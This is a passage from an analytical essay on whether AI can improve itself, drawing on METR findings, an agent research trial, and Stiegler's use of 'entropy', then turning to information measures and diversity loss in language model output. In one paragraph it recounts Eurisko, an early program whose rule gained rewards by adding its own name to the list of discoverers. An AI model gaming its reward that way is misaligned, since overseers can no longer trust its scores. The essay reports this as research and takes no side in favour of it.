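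Nobody has measured this middle link well. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released with its first coding agent in February 2025, when the benefit to engineers was uncertain. In spring 2026, Anthropic's engineers estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point. The product of the links is then a little under 0.6, so on this estimate the acceleration would fade. To reach the threshold, the engineers would have needed to be roughly ten times as productive.

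Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample and its framing, and its previous research had found that people estimate such gains badly. If the true gain was smaller, the loop is weaker still. On the other hand, 9 per cent is an average over more than a year in which agents went from a novelty to a daily tool, and the latest points may have been worth far more than the first. Cunningham and colleagues expect the figure to rise and do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration soon. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, goes much further in an estimate they quote, giving a 60 per cent chance that some AI system will be able to build its own successor unaided by the end of 2028.

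METR later spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic's confidential research, interviewing people and examining results from unreleased models. According to Știrile ProTV's *Inteligența artificială începe să-și accelereze propria dezvoltare*, METR found that the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. It was confident that faster growth in training computing was not the reason, and it attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI, though it called that figure uncertain. This is better evidence than a staff survey, and it makes it hard to argue that AI contributes nothing to its own development. But a single increase in pace is compatible with any value of r. Showing that r is above 1 would require the pace to keep rising while the number of people and chips stayed the same. METR also found that AI could not yet make very significant contributions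 on its own at the essential stages of training.

### A test on unpublished research

Most tests of automated research give an agent a number to improve, such as the time it takes to train a small model. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested what happens without one. They gave an agent the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not made public. Each paper's authors then graded the agent's paper on the same question as if they were reviewing it for the conference. The agent couldn't look up the answers, and the graders had spent months on the same problems.

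One question was whether researchers can separate a language model's personality into traits and control each one by changing the model's weights. The other concerned models that make predictions from tables of data, such as patients' records. These models can become unreliable without warning when new patients differ from the old ones. The agent had to use something special about how these models work to design an alarm that goes off when accuracy drops, but not when the data changes harmlessly.

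The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8. Each had six days, $3,000 to run the model, additional credit for GPU experiments, its own computer, and web access. Each could start subagents, including one that saw only the finished paper and reviewed it like a conference referee.

The agents did all the engineering. They searched the literature, repaired broken computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. People stepped in only for things like a bug in the surrounding software, a deadline extension and a request for clearer prose. Before the runs, 9 of the 11 collaborators who answered the question had predicted that the agents would get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve.

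The authors rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6, although they had found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas. The agents went wrong after those hypotheses did badly. The agent working on personality had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The agent working on the alarm considered six approaches and discarded them all within 14 hours, based on small experiments. It spent its remaining 110 hours arguing that a model's internal workings offer no signal that beats simpler methods, which one of the graders called "a huge leap" from a few failed attempts.

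The agents had their own reviewing agent, which never recommended acceptance and raised many of the objections that the human graders raised later. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Neither started again, although both could have, and both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second test with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software. This agent found a real data set in which the population had changed, whereas the first had relied mostly on artificial changes. But it used up its money in just over two days, ran experiments too small to settle anything and contributed nothing new. In a smaller trial of recursive self-improvement, they asked Claude Fable 5 to improve the agents' working instructions after studying the failures in some pilot runs. The trial failed in much the same way as the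 research had. Claude made sweeping changes on the basis of single incidents, and none of the changes seemed to help.

Two papers and a handful of runs are a small sample. The graders knew they were reading a machine's work, and they may have preferred their own approach. Several members of the core team were, by their own account, already known to doubt that runaway self-improvement is near. The agents also had to submit something, which may have pushed one of them towards its sweeping negative result. No human newcomer attempted the same questions in the same six days. A good doctoral student might have failed too, though she would probably not have stopped with most of her budget left.

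The result still helps locate the difficulty. The agents could propose ideas and run experiments, and they had access to sound criticism, but they did not use it to change what they were trying to show. Stiegler would have recognised this as a failure to break with an automatism, and it fits the reading on which calculation only works to a given standard and reason revises it. But three main runs cannot show that no machine will ever make that break. Kirgis and colleagues disagreed among themselves about whether the agents lacked creativity or had merely fixed on an idea too early, and the second sounds like a problem that better training might fix.

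### Exceptional ideas or many checkable gains

Whether this failure matters for self-improvement depends on what the improvement consists of. Kirgis and colleagues admit that open-ended research may not be on the critical path. An engineer can test a change to a training program by running it and checking whether it reaches the same score with less computing. Seventy successive savings of 1 per cent roughly double the program's efficiency, even if none of them is a memorable idea.

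Agents are already good at improving AI systems. AIDE², a system from the company Weco, improves the tools and instructions of an automated experimenter. It ran for eight days without supervision and kept seven successive improvements, according to Huxiu's *AI是如何一步步学着改进自己的？* (2026), an overview on a Chinese technology site. The gains held up on tasks the system had not seen. But nobody has shown that the improved version is better at making the next improvement, which recursive self-improvement requires. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Wen, 2026), a survey of the field, similarly concludes that systems can keep useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at producing further ones, but that no study has shown improvement that reliably accelerates.

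Small gains may also run out. Cunningham and colleagues point out that if a piece of code already uses half of a chip's capacity, perfecting it can only double the speed. Similarly, if a program has two stages that use equal resources, perfecting one can at most halve the total. If agents cut the first stage's use a hundredfold, the total falls from 2 units to 1.01, and further gains depend almost entirely on the second stage. Agents that work only on what is easy to check would make rapid progress at first and then stall.

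Huxiu's *递归自我改进* (2026) cites a finding that verification accounted for 75 to 94 per cent of the cost of self-improvement. Verification can also go wrong, because a system optimised for a score may raise it without getting better. Eurisko, a program from the early 1980s that revised its own rules of thumb, rewarded rules that had contributed to discoveries, and one rule gained rewards by adding its own name to the list of discoverers. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Reed (2026) argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that automating AI research would not be enough to produce superintelligence.

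If checkable gains are nevertheless enough to keep the loop going, machines could improve themselves at great speed even if Stiegler is right that no calculation opens a new course. They would get better each year at whatever people can score, but the standards would stay where the laboratories had set them. Intelligence (I) would grow without noesis growing. Stiegler would have seen this as an extreme case of the understanding outgrowing reason. As a way out, Cunningham and colleagues mention that a narrow system optimized for a better score might find by chance an algorithm that lets models learn from experience as they work. If models trained in that way began to revise their own questions, the loop would have produced what Stiegler's strong claim rules out.

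Others think the decisive step is a single idea nobody has had yet. *Foom & Doom 1* argues that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" still to discover, that the human brain proves it exists, and that discovering it would suddenly produce far more powerful AI from far less computing. Kurzweil's history offers some support for the importance of such steps. His curve kept rising because people changed technologies, for example from vacuum tubes to transistors, which they could not have reached by improving vacuum tubes. The curve alone does not show whether a machine could have made such a change.

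Researchers should be able to test whether progress depends on exceptional ideas. They could list the changes that went into a new model, then retrain smaller versions with one change removed at a time to measure how much each contributed. If removing three changes out of three hundred undid most of the progress, then progress would depend on exceptional ideas, and the next step would be to ask where those three came from. A company could also let agents continue improving its models for a year with no new ideas from people. If the gains stopped and returned only when researchers rejoined, that would be strong evidence that self-improvement needs something the agents lack. If the gains continued at the same rate, and some of the agents' changes were among the few that mattered, that would be evidence against Stiegler.

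OpenAI has begun to collect information of the first kind, though only by asking its staff. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, the researchers on the main stage of training credited every central idea to people. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some of them described working out ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's programming assistant, as Infobae reports. One credited Codex with key insights. Another said the main idea was his own but worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers on later training and on safety monitoring still traced all their ideas to people, and some complained that the agents lacked "research taste". One interviewee had no confidence that people would keep their lead in ideas for long.

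An idea that comes out of a conversation is hard to credit to either side. Good imagined a machine that designs its successor while people look on. The researchers who talked to Codex were closer to what Stiegler meant by thinking with an artefact, and nobody can tell from their recollections alone whether they would have had the idea without it. OpenAI could learn more by giving several teams the same problem, only some of them with the assistant, and having judges compare the ideas without knowing which teams used it.

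## Whether "entropy" means the same in physics, information and culture

When Stiegler calls computation entropic, he could mean that computers give off heat, that calculation reduces information or variety, or that societies run by calculation lose knowledge. Evidence for one of these claims is not evidence for the others. For example, a computer that gives off a lot of heat could still help people learn.

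### The heat of computation

In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, worked out the least heat a computer must give off when it erases data. A memory cell that might hold 0 or 1 has two possible states, so W = 2. Erasing it means setting it to 0 whatever it held before, which leaves W = 1. By Boltzmann's formula, the cell's entropy falls by k ln 2. The second law does not let the total fall, so the surroundings must gain at least as much entropy, and at temperature T this takes at least kT ln 2 of heat. At 300 kelvin, the temperature of a warm room, the minimum is

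1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 300 × 0.693 ≈ 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit

Today's chips use far more energy than Landauer's minimum. A processor that draws 700 watts and performs 10¹⁵ operations a second uses 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules per operation. That is about 240 million times the minimum for one bit, although each operation changes many bits.

Most physicists accept Landauer's argument, but Lairez (2025) rejects it in *Disentangling Brillouin’s negentropy law of information and Landauer’s law on data erasure*. He thinks Landauer confused information, which depends on what an observer knows, with data, which are marks on a device. He prefers Léon Brillouin's older law, under which the energy is used in acquiring information. Longo (2019), in *Information at the Threshold of Interpretation*, accepts Landauer's principle and cites experiments that support it. On either view, the energy required doesn't depend on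 what the bits mean, so erasing a bit of a new proof takes as much energy as erasing a bit of an advertisement.

The International Energy Agency's *Energy and AI* (2025) estimated that data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, roughly 1.5 per cent of the world's consumption, and expected the figure to more than double by 2030. Nearly all of this electricity ends up as heat. This electricity use is a serious matter for power grids and the climate, but it isn't evidence of whether the computers' output is inventive. The bodies of eight billion people, at 100 watts each, give off about 17 times as much heat as the data centres did, and that doesn't make human thought unoriginal.

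### What measures of information leave out

Shannon's H describes a source of messages, while Chaitin's measure describes a single string by the length of the shortest program that prints it. Mathematicians usually call this length Kolmogorov complexity, after Andrei Kolmogorov, who proposed it independently in the 1960s, and write it K(x) for a string x. Switching to another programming language changes K(x) by no more than a fixed amount, however long x is. No program can compute K for every string, because such a program could also solve Turing's halting problem. A compression program can only give an upper limit on K(x).

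The table compares four texts, each a million characters long and written with 26 letters and a space. The figure for English comes from Shannon, who had people guess the next letter of a text and estimated in 1951 that each letter carries between 0.6 and 1.3 bits.

| Text | Shannon entropy per character | Kolmogorov complexity, roughly |
|---|---|---|
| The letter "a" over and over | 0 bits | a few hundred bits |
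| Characters drawn at random | 4.75 bits | 4.75 million bits |
| English prose | about 1 bit | 1 to 2 million bits |
| Random characters, each written four times | 1.19 bits | 1.19 million bits |

Both measures score the random text highest and the repeated letter lowest, though neither text means anything. The last text, which might begin "ttttqqqqaaaa", scores about the same as English and is also meaningless. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that such measures don't require a text to be well formed or true.

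Less information, in these senses, can go with more knowledge. Before an astronomer finds the law of a planet's orbit, she can describe a thousand recorded positions only by listing them all. Once she knows the law, she can reproduce the list from it, using a few numbers and some small corrections. Her shortest known description of the data has shrunk because she understands them better.

### The constant sequence

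In *Anthropocene, exosomatization and negentropy*, a chapter of *Bifurcate*, Montévil, Stiegler and colleagues also argue that information isn't meaning. As evidence, they write that "a constant binary sequence has maximum information" in Shannon's sense, that a random sequence has the most in Kolmogorov's sense, and that both therefore contain more information than a Shakespeare play of the same length.

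The statement about the constant sequence is wrong under Shannon's formula, which gives a source that always sends 0 an entropy of 0. A single message of probability p carries −log₂ p bits, so if 0 and 1 are equally likely, twenty zeros carry 20 bits, the same as any other sequence of twenty digits. Twenty zeros would be the most informative message only if the source rarely sent a 0.

The statement makes sense, however, if "information" means what Brillouin called negentropy. Shannon's H is the receiver's uncertainty before a message arrives, and so also the uncertainty the message removes. Brillouin meant what a physicist already knows about a system. The system's entropy is her remaining uncertainty, so the more entropy there is, the less information she has.

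The ten coins on the table show the difference. The observer across the room, who can only count the heads, starts with 10 bits of uncertainty. If she counts ten heads, only one arrangement is possible, so she gains all 10 bits. If she counts five, 252 arrangements are possible, which leaves about 8 bits of uncertainty, so she gains only about 2. The constant row therefore gives her the most information in Brillouin's sense.

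This reading probably explains the chapter, because Longo, one of its co-authors, uses Brillouin's convention elsewhere. *Reductionist perspectives and the notion of information*, by Perret and Longo, treats "Shannon-Brillouin" as one theory, in which information falls as entropy rises, and contrasts it with Kolmogorov complexity, which rises with entropy. In his 2019 essay, Longo describes Shannon's formula as Boltzmann's with the opposite sign. But Shannon's H and physical entropy have the same sign, and Lairez converts one into the other by multiplying by ln 2. In *Information et entropie*, Triclot finds that Brillouin and Norbert Wiener drew the analogy between information and entropy differently because they relied on two ideas of probability, as a state of knowledge and as a frequency.

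The chapter also calls Shannon's and Kolmogorov's frameworks incompatible, but they mostly agree when entropy has the sign Shannon gave it. If a short program can describe a source, the average Kolmogorov complexity per symbol of its long messages is close to its Shannon entropy. The chapter's main conclusion still holds after this correction, since neither measure can be used to recognise a Shakespeare play.

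### Whether calculation can add information

The strongest mathematical support for the claim that calculation loses information is a theorem called the data-processing inequality. It uses mutual information, written I(X;Y), which is the number of bits by which learning Y reduces one's uncertainty about X. If a program computes Z from Y alone, then

I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y)

Suppose the police need to identify one digit on a number plate. If all ten digits are equally likely, the uncertainty is log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits. A blurred photograph shows that the digit is a 3 or an 8, with equal chances, which leaves 1 bit. The photograph therefore contains about 2.3 bits of information about the digit. A program may sharpen the picture to show a clear 8, but the 8 will be wrong half the time. Only new evidence, such as a second photograph, can identify the digit.

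Likewise, a company cannot learn more about its customers by processing their records than the records contain. This fits Rouvroy's point about the plans that people dropped without leaving a trace. But the inequality holds for every kind of processing, including a detective's thinking, so under it people have an advantage over machines only if they know something else. It also allows variety to increase. A program with a randomiser can turn one request into a thousand different poems, though the poems will contain no more information about the request's subject than the request did.

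Shannon's theory also ignores how long it takes to work something out. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) proposes a measure that takes this into account. An observer with limited computing time describes some data in two parts, a program that captures regularities within the time allowed and a list of the details the program fails to predict. The observer picks the program that makes the whole description as short as possible. The length of that program is the data's epiplexity, and the expected length of the remaining details is the data's time-bounded entropy.

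For the repeated letter, a tiny program is enough and no details remain. The program for random characters is also tiny, because they have no regularities to capture, and nearly everything goes into the details. If each random character is written four times, the program needs one more simple rule. A large enough body of English justifies a long program that includes spelling, grammar and a good deal about the world. Such a body of English therefore has the highest epiplexity of these texts, although neither Shannon's measure nor Kolmogorov's ranks it highest.

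It also makes precise the claim that computation can create usable structure. The rules of chess fit on a page, and an observer with unlimited time could use them to work out the best move in every position. That observer would find nothing in a million games between two chess programs that was not already in the rules and the programs. A person with only an hour can find openings and traps in those games that she would never have worked out from the rules. The computer has produced something she can learn, even though it received no new evidence from outside the game.

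Real observers all have limited time, so calculation does not always destroy structure for them. This weakens the general claim that computation is entropic, but it doesn't refute Stiegler's claim that no calculation opens a new course. Epiplexity doesn't measure truth or importance, so an encyclopedia of an invented country could have as much of it as an encyclopedia of France. And what the chess player learns only helps her win a game whose aim was fixed beforehand.

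### Why Stiegler calls uniformity high entropy

Longo warns that the same formula can describe different things. Replacing the imaginary number and Planck's constant in Schrödinger's equation with suitable ordinary constants gives an equation for the spread of heat. When "entropy" is applied to culture, there is not even a shared formula, and the usual entropy formula gives the opposite of Stiegler's result.

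If 100 shops on a high street each have a different owner, the uncertainty (Shannon entropy) about who owns a shop picked at random is log₂ 100, or 6.6 bits. If five chains take over twenty shops each, it falls to log₂ 5, or 2.3 bits. Stiegler calls this change a rise in entropy, and others have adopted his usage. *Un avenir commun au sein de la société numérique* (Vanvlasselaer, 2025) describes the effect of online platforms as a shift towards "higher entropy", with less complexity and differentiation.

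Vanvlasselaer also compares the platforms to selective filters and control gates. In physics, such a gate would lower the entropy of a gas. James Clerk Maxwell imagined a demon at a door between two boxes of gas who lets fast molecules through one way and slow ones the other, until one box is hot and the other cold. Brillouin pointed out that the demon has to use energy to detect the molecules, which raises entropy elsewhere by at least as much. A music service that sorts listeners by taste resembles the demon, because it creates order among the listeners while its data centre gives off heat.

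In physics, however, mixing does make things more uniform as entropy rises. Suppose one town has only rye bakers and another, equally large, has only wheat bakers. If half the bakers in each town move to the other, both towns end up with the same mixture, and the uncertainty about which bread a baker in either town makes rises from 0 to 1 bit. Two gases mix in the same way when someone removes the wall between them, and in this case Stiegler's usage agrees with the formulas.

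If the wheat bakers instead drive the rye bakers out of business everywhere, the towns also become alike, but the entropy falls to 0. Most of Stiegler's examples, such as chain stores and disappearing languages, are closer to this second case. In both cases, the mutual information between town and bread falls from 1 bit to 0, so knowing the town no longer helps a visitor predict the bread. This drop matches what Stiegler meant by the loss of locality more closely than entropy does, and a researcher could calculate it from ordinary business records.

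The result would still depend on what the researcher counts. Stiegler conceded that negentropy is always defined in relation to an observer, and Lairez shows that something similar is true in physics. Mixing two gases raises entropy only if the observer treats them as different. Likewise, someone who doesn't care which bread she eats would see no change in the two towns. But physicists who agree on which gases to distinguish can check their answer by measuring the work needed to separate them again. Researchers who study culture have no comparable check. If one counts owners and another counts recipes, they can reach opposite conclusions about the same street.

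### The shifting sense of "improbable"

In thermodynamics, a state is improbable if few microscopic arrangements produce it, as with ten heads in ten coin tosses. In information theory, a message is improbable if the source seldom sends it, as when a forecaster in Cairo announces snow. Stiegler often uses the word differently, for events such as the residents' decision to close their town centre to cars, which had no probability at all if nobody had listed it among the possibilities.

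Conflating these senses hides a flaw in the argument that algorithms raise entropy because they favour what is probable. Entropy rises as a system moves towards more probable states, but "probable" here means "producible in many ways", whereas the outputs that algorithms favour are probable in the sense of "frequent in the records". A program that always chose the most frequent next word would produce text with zero entropy, because every word would be certain. To reach maximum entropy, it would have to choose words at random from the whole dictionary.

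The same confusion can make a remedy look better than it is. If a music service recommended rarely played songs more often, it would raise the Shannon entropy of what people hear, which might be welcome. But those songs were already in the catalogue, so the change would not by itself produce the kind of departure Stiegler was looking for.

### Critics of the borrowed word

The writer Louis Armand, in Diffractions Collective's *Entropology*, objects first to Stiegler's physics. Stiegler wrote that life defers entropy by retaining energy and organising it into organs. Armand replies that living things cannot simply retain energy, because they have to eat, and that they channel entropy efficiently rather than resisting it. He relies on the physicist Jeremy England, who argued that a group of atoms driven by an outside source of energy will often rearrange itself to dissipate more energy.

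This correction of Stiegler's wording is fair, but it doesn't affect most of his position, because he took his idea of local order from Schrödinger, who had already allowed for this dissipation. England's proposal is a hypothesis about how life began and evolved. Armand goes further by treating a drive towards dissipation as the rationale of all evolution. If Armand were right, the heat from data centres would be even weaker evidence of decline, because flourishing life would also dissipate a great deal of energy.

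Armand's other objection is harder to answer. When Stiegler says that freedom "produces negentropy", he treats a physical quantity as if it were a political cause with its own aim. Armand thinks this retells the old story of humanity as the hero of history in new vocabulary. The difficulty remains even if one doesn't accept his whole reading. Physics provides no reason to prefer low entropy to high, and a prison can be more orderly than a market, so Stiegler needs a separate argument about which forms of order are worth keeping.

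In *Entropy and Negativity*, Haukedal and Mylonas (2024) are more sympathetic. They build on Stiegler's understanding of entropy but deny that entropy is the same as disorganisation. They argue that it can be a source of creativity locally, even though the overall tendency threatens whatever has to keep reproducing itself. They think Stiegler's criticism of dialectics, the tradition in which opposites depend on each other, was one-sided, and they use Hegel's idea of negativity to describe how entropy and anti-entropy work together. They also use the idea of habit, since organisms need both stability and the capacity to change. For example, a violinist has to practise a passage until it is automatic, but has to loosen that habit to play it differently.

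This fits the biology better than the idea that life simply opposes entropy, because cells depend on the random spreading of molecules. It also means that calling a technology entropic is not a criticism unless the critic shows that the disorder is harmful or that nothing reorganises it.

Stiegler's defenders can answer many of these objections by pointing out that he wrote "anthropy" rather than "entropy". They can argue that anthropy is a separate concept that doesn't have to obey Shannon's formula, just as "social pressure" doesn't have to be measured in pascals. This defence is reasonable, and it removes the contradiction about uniform high streets.

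But if anthropy is a separate concept, the second law doesn't support claims about it, and "computation is entropic" becomes a claim about society that needs social evidence. The defence also fits only part of what Stiegler's circle wanted. *Carbon and silicon*, a chapter by Internation, the group he gathered for *Bifurcate*, calls for a general theory of thermodynamic, biological and informational entropy. Such a theory would have to explain how these quantities are related, and changing the spelling to "anthropy" doesn't explain it.

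In the interview *Complexity, Information and Diversity, in Science and in Democracy*, Longo and Bartolini discuss biologists who apply "information" to living things without saying which theory they mean. Longo tells them to state exactly which mathematical properties carry over, or to "use another word and concept or another explicit theory". Anyone who applies "entropy" to culture should do the same.

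### An attempt at measurement

*Coupling Physical Entropy Production and Semantic Diversity in Generative AI Ecosystems* (Capocelli, 2026), which has not been peer reviewed, comes closer to meeting it. Capocelli, a process engineer, keeps the energy that computers use separate from the diversity of what people and machines write. He groups a body of texts by meaning and applies Shannon's formula, with natural logarithms, to the share of text in each group. Raising e to this entropy gives the effective number of groups, which is the number of equally large groups that would have the same entropy. Homogenisation is therefore a fall in entropy in his model, the reverse of Stiegler's usage.

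The model describes what happens when people keep publishing AI-generated text that draws on earlier text. If a group has the share p, its share in the new AI text is

pᵝ / Σ pᵝ

When β is 1, the shares stay the same, and when it is above 1, large groups grow at the expense of small ones. Suppose four groups start with shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent, equivalent to 3.6 effective groups. With β at 2, the shares move to about 53, 30, 13 and 3 per cent, or 2.9 effective groups. After another round, the effective number falls to 2.1.

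Independent human writing works against this. Capocelli calculates its share of new material as

(1 − λ) / (1 + r)

where r is the amount of AI text for each unit of human text and λ is the degree to which people's own writing has come to resemble the AI's. If there is twice as much AI text as human text and λ is 0.4, only a fifth of the new material is independent. Diversity shrinks, in the model, when this share is too small. The λ term captures something close to Stiegler's worry, because people can go on writing as much as before and still contribute less that is their own.

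The contraction, however, follows from the assumption that β is above 1. With β below 1, the same formula would spread the shares out. Capocelli presents the model as a framework for later studies and does not estimate β from real texts. The results would also depend on how a researcher groups the texts, and Capocelli says that his entropy doesn't measure truth, originality or depth. It could measure one part of anthropy, the loss of variety in writing, but not whether people know less.

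### Saying "loss of diversity" instead

Stiegler's strong claim, that no calculation can produce a new course, does not need the word "entropy", because none of his reasons for it depend on thermodynamics. His claim that generalised calculation destroys local diversity does not need the word either, and is easier to test without it. Someone who makes that claim then has to say what is becoming less diverse, where, and since when. They might find that variety is shrinking within each town while growing across the country, or the reverse.

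The claim does lose the suggestion that decline happens unless something prevents it. No law of physics makes cultures grow more alike. The United States had fewer than a hundred breweries in the late 1970s and has thousands today. Whether a technology reduces or increases variety therefore depends on how people use it and who profits from it, which is roughly what Stiegler meant when he called every technique a pharmakon.

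A loss of knowledge needs separate evidence from a loss of diversity, because diversity can fall while knowledge grows. In the early nineteenth century, doctors had many theories about why women died of fever after giving birth in hospital. Today nearly all doctors accept that bacteria usually cause it and that clean hands save lives. Opinion has become more uniform because people know more. Stiegler could reply that knowledge is something people practise, and that a nurse who washes her hands only when a sensor beeps may have lost it. A hospital could test this by switching off the sensors for a week and asking staff to explain when and why they wash.

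## Whether language models remove the improbable

Anne Alombert, who co-wrote the lexicon in *Bifurcate*, applies Stiegler's worry about the probable to language models in *L'intelligence artificielle peut-elle être collective ?* (2025). She argues that a person's writing is singular because the writer draws on memories that nobody else has and imagines a reader. If the writer leaves the task to ChatGPT, it instead calculates the most probable expressions from averages of past ones, much as a phone completes a message. Singular expressions are too rare in the data to count, so the calculation eliminates them. But Alombert thinks culture renews itself through these expressions, because an invention departs from the norm and may take decades to win acceptance. She also expects generated text to dominate the internet and enter the training data of later models, which would make their output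 even more uniform.

Alombert blames the harm on near-monopolies and the business models they have chosen, not on digital writing itself. Her counter-examples are Wikipedia, whose contributors debate each article in the open, and Tournesol, a platform whose algorithm recommends videos based on how people rate their public usefulness.

These two parts of her argument are in tension. If predicting words necessarily removes the improbable, a publicly owned model would remove it too. A different owner could help only if the loss comes from choices people make while building and running a model.

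### Sampling and temperature

A language model gives each possible next word a probability that depends on the text so far, rather than averaging past texts. If half of all writers spell a word "colour" and half spell it "color", the model gives each spelling a probability of about a half. A rare word can also be probable in some contexts. "Toves" hardly ever occurs in English, but it is almost certain after the opening words of Lewis Carroll's "Jabberwocky".

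The model's probabilities also leave open which word comes next, because the program draws it at random. A setting called temperature, T, controls how far the draw favours the likeliest words. It works by the same formula as Capocelli's model of AI-generated text, with 1/T in place of β. Many services also use a cut-off called top-p. With top-p at 0.9, the program keeps the likeliest words until their probabilities add up to 0.9 and discards the rest. Here is the effect on four possible next words:

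| Word | T = ½ | T = 1 | T = 2 | T = 1 with top-p 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.786 | 0.60 | 0.450 | 0.667 |
| B | 0.196 | 0.30 | 0.318 | 0.333 |
| C | 0.018 | 0.09 | 0.174 | 0 |
| D | 0.0002 | 0.01 | 0.058 | 0 |

At temperature 2, the rarest word is picked about six times as often as it would be at the model's own probability, and at temperature ½ it is almost never picked. Only the cut-off removes it completely, as Alombert says. But whoever runs the model chooses the temperature and the cut-off, and can change both without retraining the model.

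Even without a high temperature, sampling rarely produces the most probable text. Suppose a coin lands heads 90 per cent of the time. The most likely run of 100 tosses is 100 heads, but its probability is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 3 in 100,000. Any particular run with ten tails is about 3.5 billion times less likely than 100 heads, but there are so many runs with around ten tails that one of them usually occurs. Likewise, a page of generated text almost always contains many words that were less probable than an alternative.

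So Alombert's description of the mechanism is inaccurate for a single text, but that doesn't show that the text is original. Two runs of coin tosses with tails in different places are equally dull, and a thousand differently worded pages can all contain the same idea. Her worry is better understood as being about ideas, and the later stages of training affect those more than the random draw does.

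### How training narrows the output

A base model, which has only learned to predict text, continues whatever it receives, so it may answer a question with more questions. Developers usually train it further in up to three stages. They have it imitate example answers, then adjust it towards the answers that raters prefer, and finally reward it when a program confirms that its answer is correct, such as the solution to an equation.

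Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, trace part of the loss of variety to the second stage. Psychologists have found that people like what is familiar and easy to process. Raters may therefore prefer a conventional answer to an unusual one that is just as good. Zhang and colleagues write the reward for an answer as

r = u + α log p

where u is how useful the answer really is, p is the probability the base model gives it, and α is the strength of the raters' taste for typical text. Training favours answers with a high reward, while a penalty of strength β keeps the model close to the base model. The best compromise gives each answer a probability proportional to

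p^γ × e^(u/β), where γ = 1 + α/β

If several answers are equally useful, the second factor is the same for all of them and doesn't affect their relative probabilities. The rest is the temperature formula, with γ in place of 1/T. For example, a base model might give four equally funny jokes probabilities of 0.60, 0.30, 0.09 and 0.01. If α equals β, γ is 2, and the trained model chooses among the jokes as the base model would at a temperature of ½. If α is five times β, γ is 6, and the trained model tells the first joke 98 per cent of the time.

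To test whether α is positive, the researchers took 6,874 pairs of answers that raters had judged equally correct. The raters tended to give the higher helpfulness rating to the answer that was more probable under a base model, and α was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another. But equally correct answers can still differ in quality. If the more probable answers were also clearer, the raters may have been rewarding clarity.

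Human taste cannot fully explain the loss of variety. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, studied Olmo 3, a family of models whose makers publish the training data and the version that results from each stage. They had 13 versions answer each prompt 16 times, across 15 kinds of task, and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. One version had learned to reason by imitating 2.3 million worked answers from two other models. This imitation removed 62 per cent of the base model's variety, and preference training then removed only 4 points more. In the version meant for ordinary conversation, imitation removed 38 points and preference training removed 23. Versions that skipped both stages and learned only from rewards kept 93 per cent on average.

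All of these versions predict the next word from probabilities, so prediction alone doesn't explain why some lost so much more variety than others. The loss depends heavily on which examples developers use, as Alombert's criticism of the industry would suggest.

Some of the lost variety was not worth keeping. When Karouzos and colleagues counted only correct answers on one set of short programming exercises, just 38 per cent of the loss remained, because part of the base model's variety came from different wrong answers. The loss is harder to judge in fiction. When asked 16 times for a story, the base model produced the equivalent of 6.9 distinct ones, and the fully trained models about 2.6. Yet a language model acting as judge chose the trained models' stories more than 97 per cent of the time. The reasoning version's stories became more alike even though its vocabulary became more varied.

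This narrowing also matters to people who want models to improve themselves. *PRISM* (2026) explains that a model learning from rewards has to try different solutions. If it keeps producing variants of one solution, it learns nothing new from the rewards and stops improving.

### Similarity between models

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) found in *Artificial Hivemind* that when one model repeats itself, using several may not add much variety. They took 100 open-ended requests based on what real users had asked and collected 50 answers to each from every model. They describe 25 of the models in detail. A program turned each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and they compared the lists. A score of 1 means that two lists, treated as vectors, point in the same direction, and a score near 0 means that the texts have little in common.

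When one model answered the same request 50 times, its answers had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79 per cent of cases. Answers from different models had an average similarity of between 0.71 and 0.82. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 and the American model GPT-4o described a line of iPhone cases in some of the same phrases, including "with bold, eye-catching". When asked for a metaphor about time, most models wrote that time is a river.

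Jiang and colleagues argued that 0.8 is high because randomly paired answers score between 0.1 and 0.2. But most of those answers respond to different requests, and two writers would score low if one described a phone case and the other a religion, regardless of how inventive they were. In a revised version of the paper, they call that range only a reference for the scale.

*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) makes a fairer comparison by pairing answers to the same request that contain different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Even these pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20 to 32 per cent of them scored above 0.8, compared with 61 per cent of all same-request pairs in one of the original tests. Much of the similarity therefore comes from answering the same request, but not all of it does.

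Schaeffer and colleagues also dispute the claim that the metaphors about time form two clusters, a large one about rivers and a smaller one about weavers. In 750 new answers from 15 models, they found a river in 80.5 per cent and many rarer comparisons in the rest, including a glacier and a calligrapher. In answers from 43 of the original models, 90 per cent used a river and about 3 per cent a weaver. Their correction makes the description more accurate but hardly removes the worry. If thirty pupils each asked one of these models for a metaphor about time, about 24 would get a river.

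Time may be a favourable example, because it was among the least varied of the twelve topics they tested. People have compared time to a river since Heraclitus. Nobody knows what share of people would do so if given the same request, so the models may be reproducing a human habit instead of narrowing it. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to find out with a small online survey, but they suspected that language models had written most of the answers, so they discarded it. Researchers could get a usable comparison by collecting handwritten answers in a supervised room.

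### Recovering variety by asking differently

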